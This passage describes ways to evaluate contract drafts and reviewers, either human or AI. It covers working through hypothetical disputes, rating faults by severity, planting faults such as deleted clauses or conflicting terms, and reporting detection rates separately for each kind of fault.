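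An evaluator can invent about five disputes, such as a defective part, a late delivery or a bankrupt buyer, and have two lawyers separately work out who would owe what. In the example above, one might answer $500,000 and the other $3 million, which would show that the contract is unclear. If they agree, the evaluator can compare their answer with what the client wanted. This is the closest a contract comes to a test run, though both lawyers may overlook the same problem and a court may disagree with them.

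The lawyers should record how serious each fault is and what it could cost the client. The worst confirmed fault determines whether the contract passes. A separate score for general quality can help compare drafts that pass.

An evaluator can find out what human or AI reviewers miss by mixing sound contracts with copies that have planted faults, such as a deleted clause, an altered amount or a conflict between two clauses. The evaluator should total the results separately for each kind of fault, because an overall score can hide a weakness in one kind. A reviewer who finds 18 of 20 faults within single clauses but only 8 of 20 conflicts between clauses has found 65% of the faults overall but missed 60% of the conflicts.

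Past disputes and later amendments are a good source of faults to plant, because they show which drafting mistakes cost clients money. Reviewers may also find real faults that nobody planted, so a senior lawyer should check each report of an unplanted fault before counting it as a false alarm, and add the confirmed faults to the next test.
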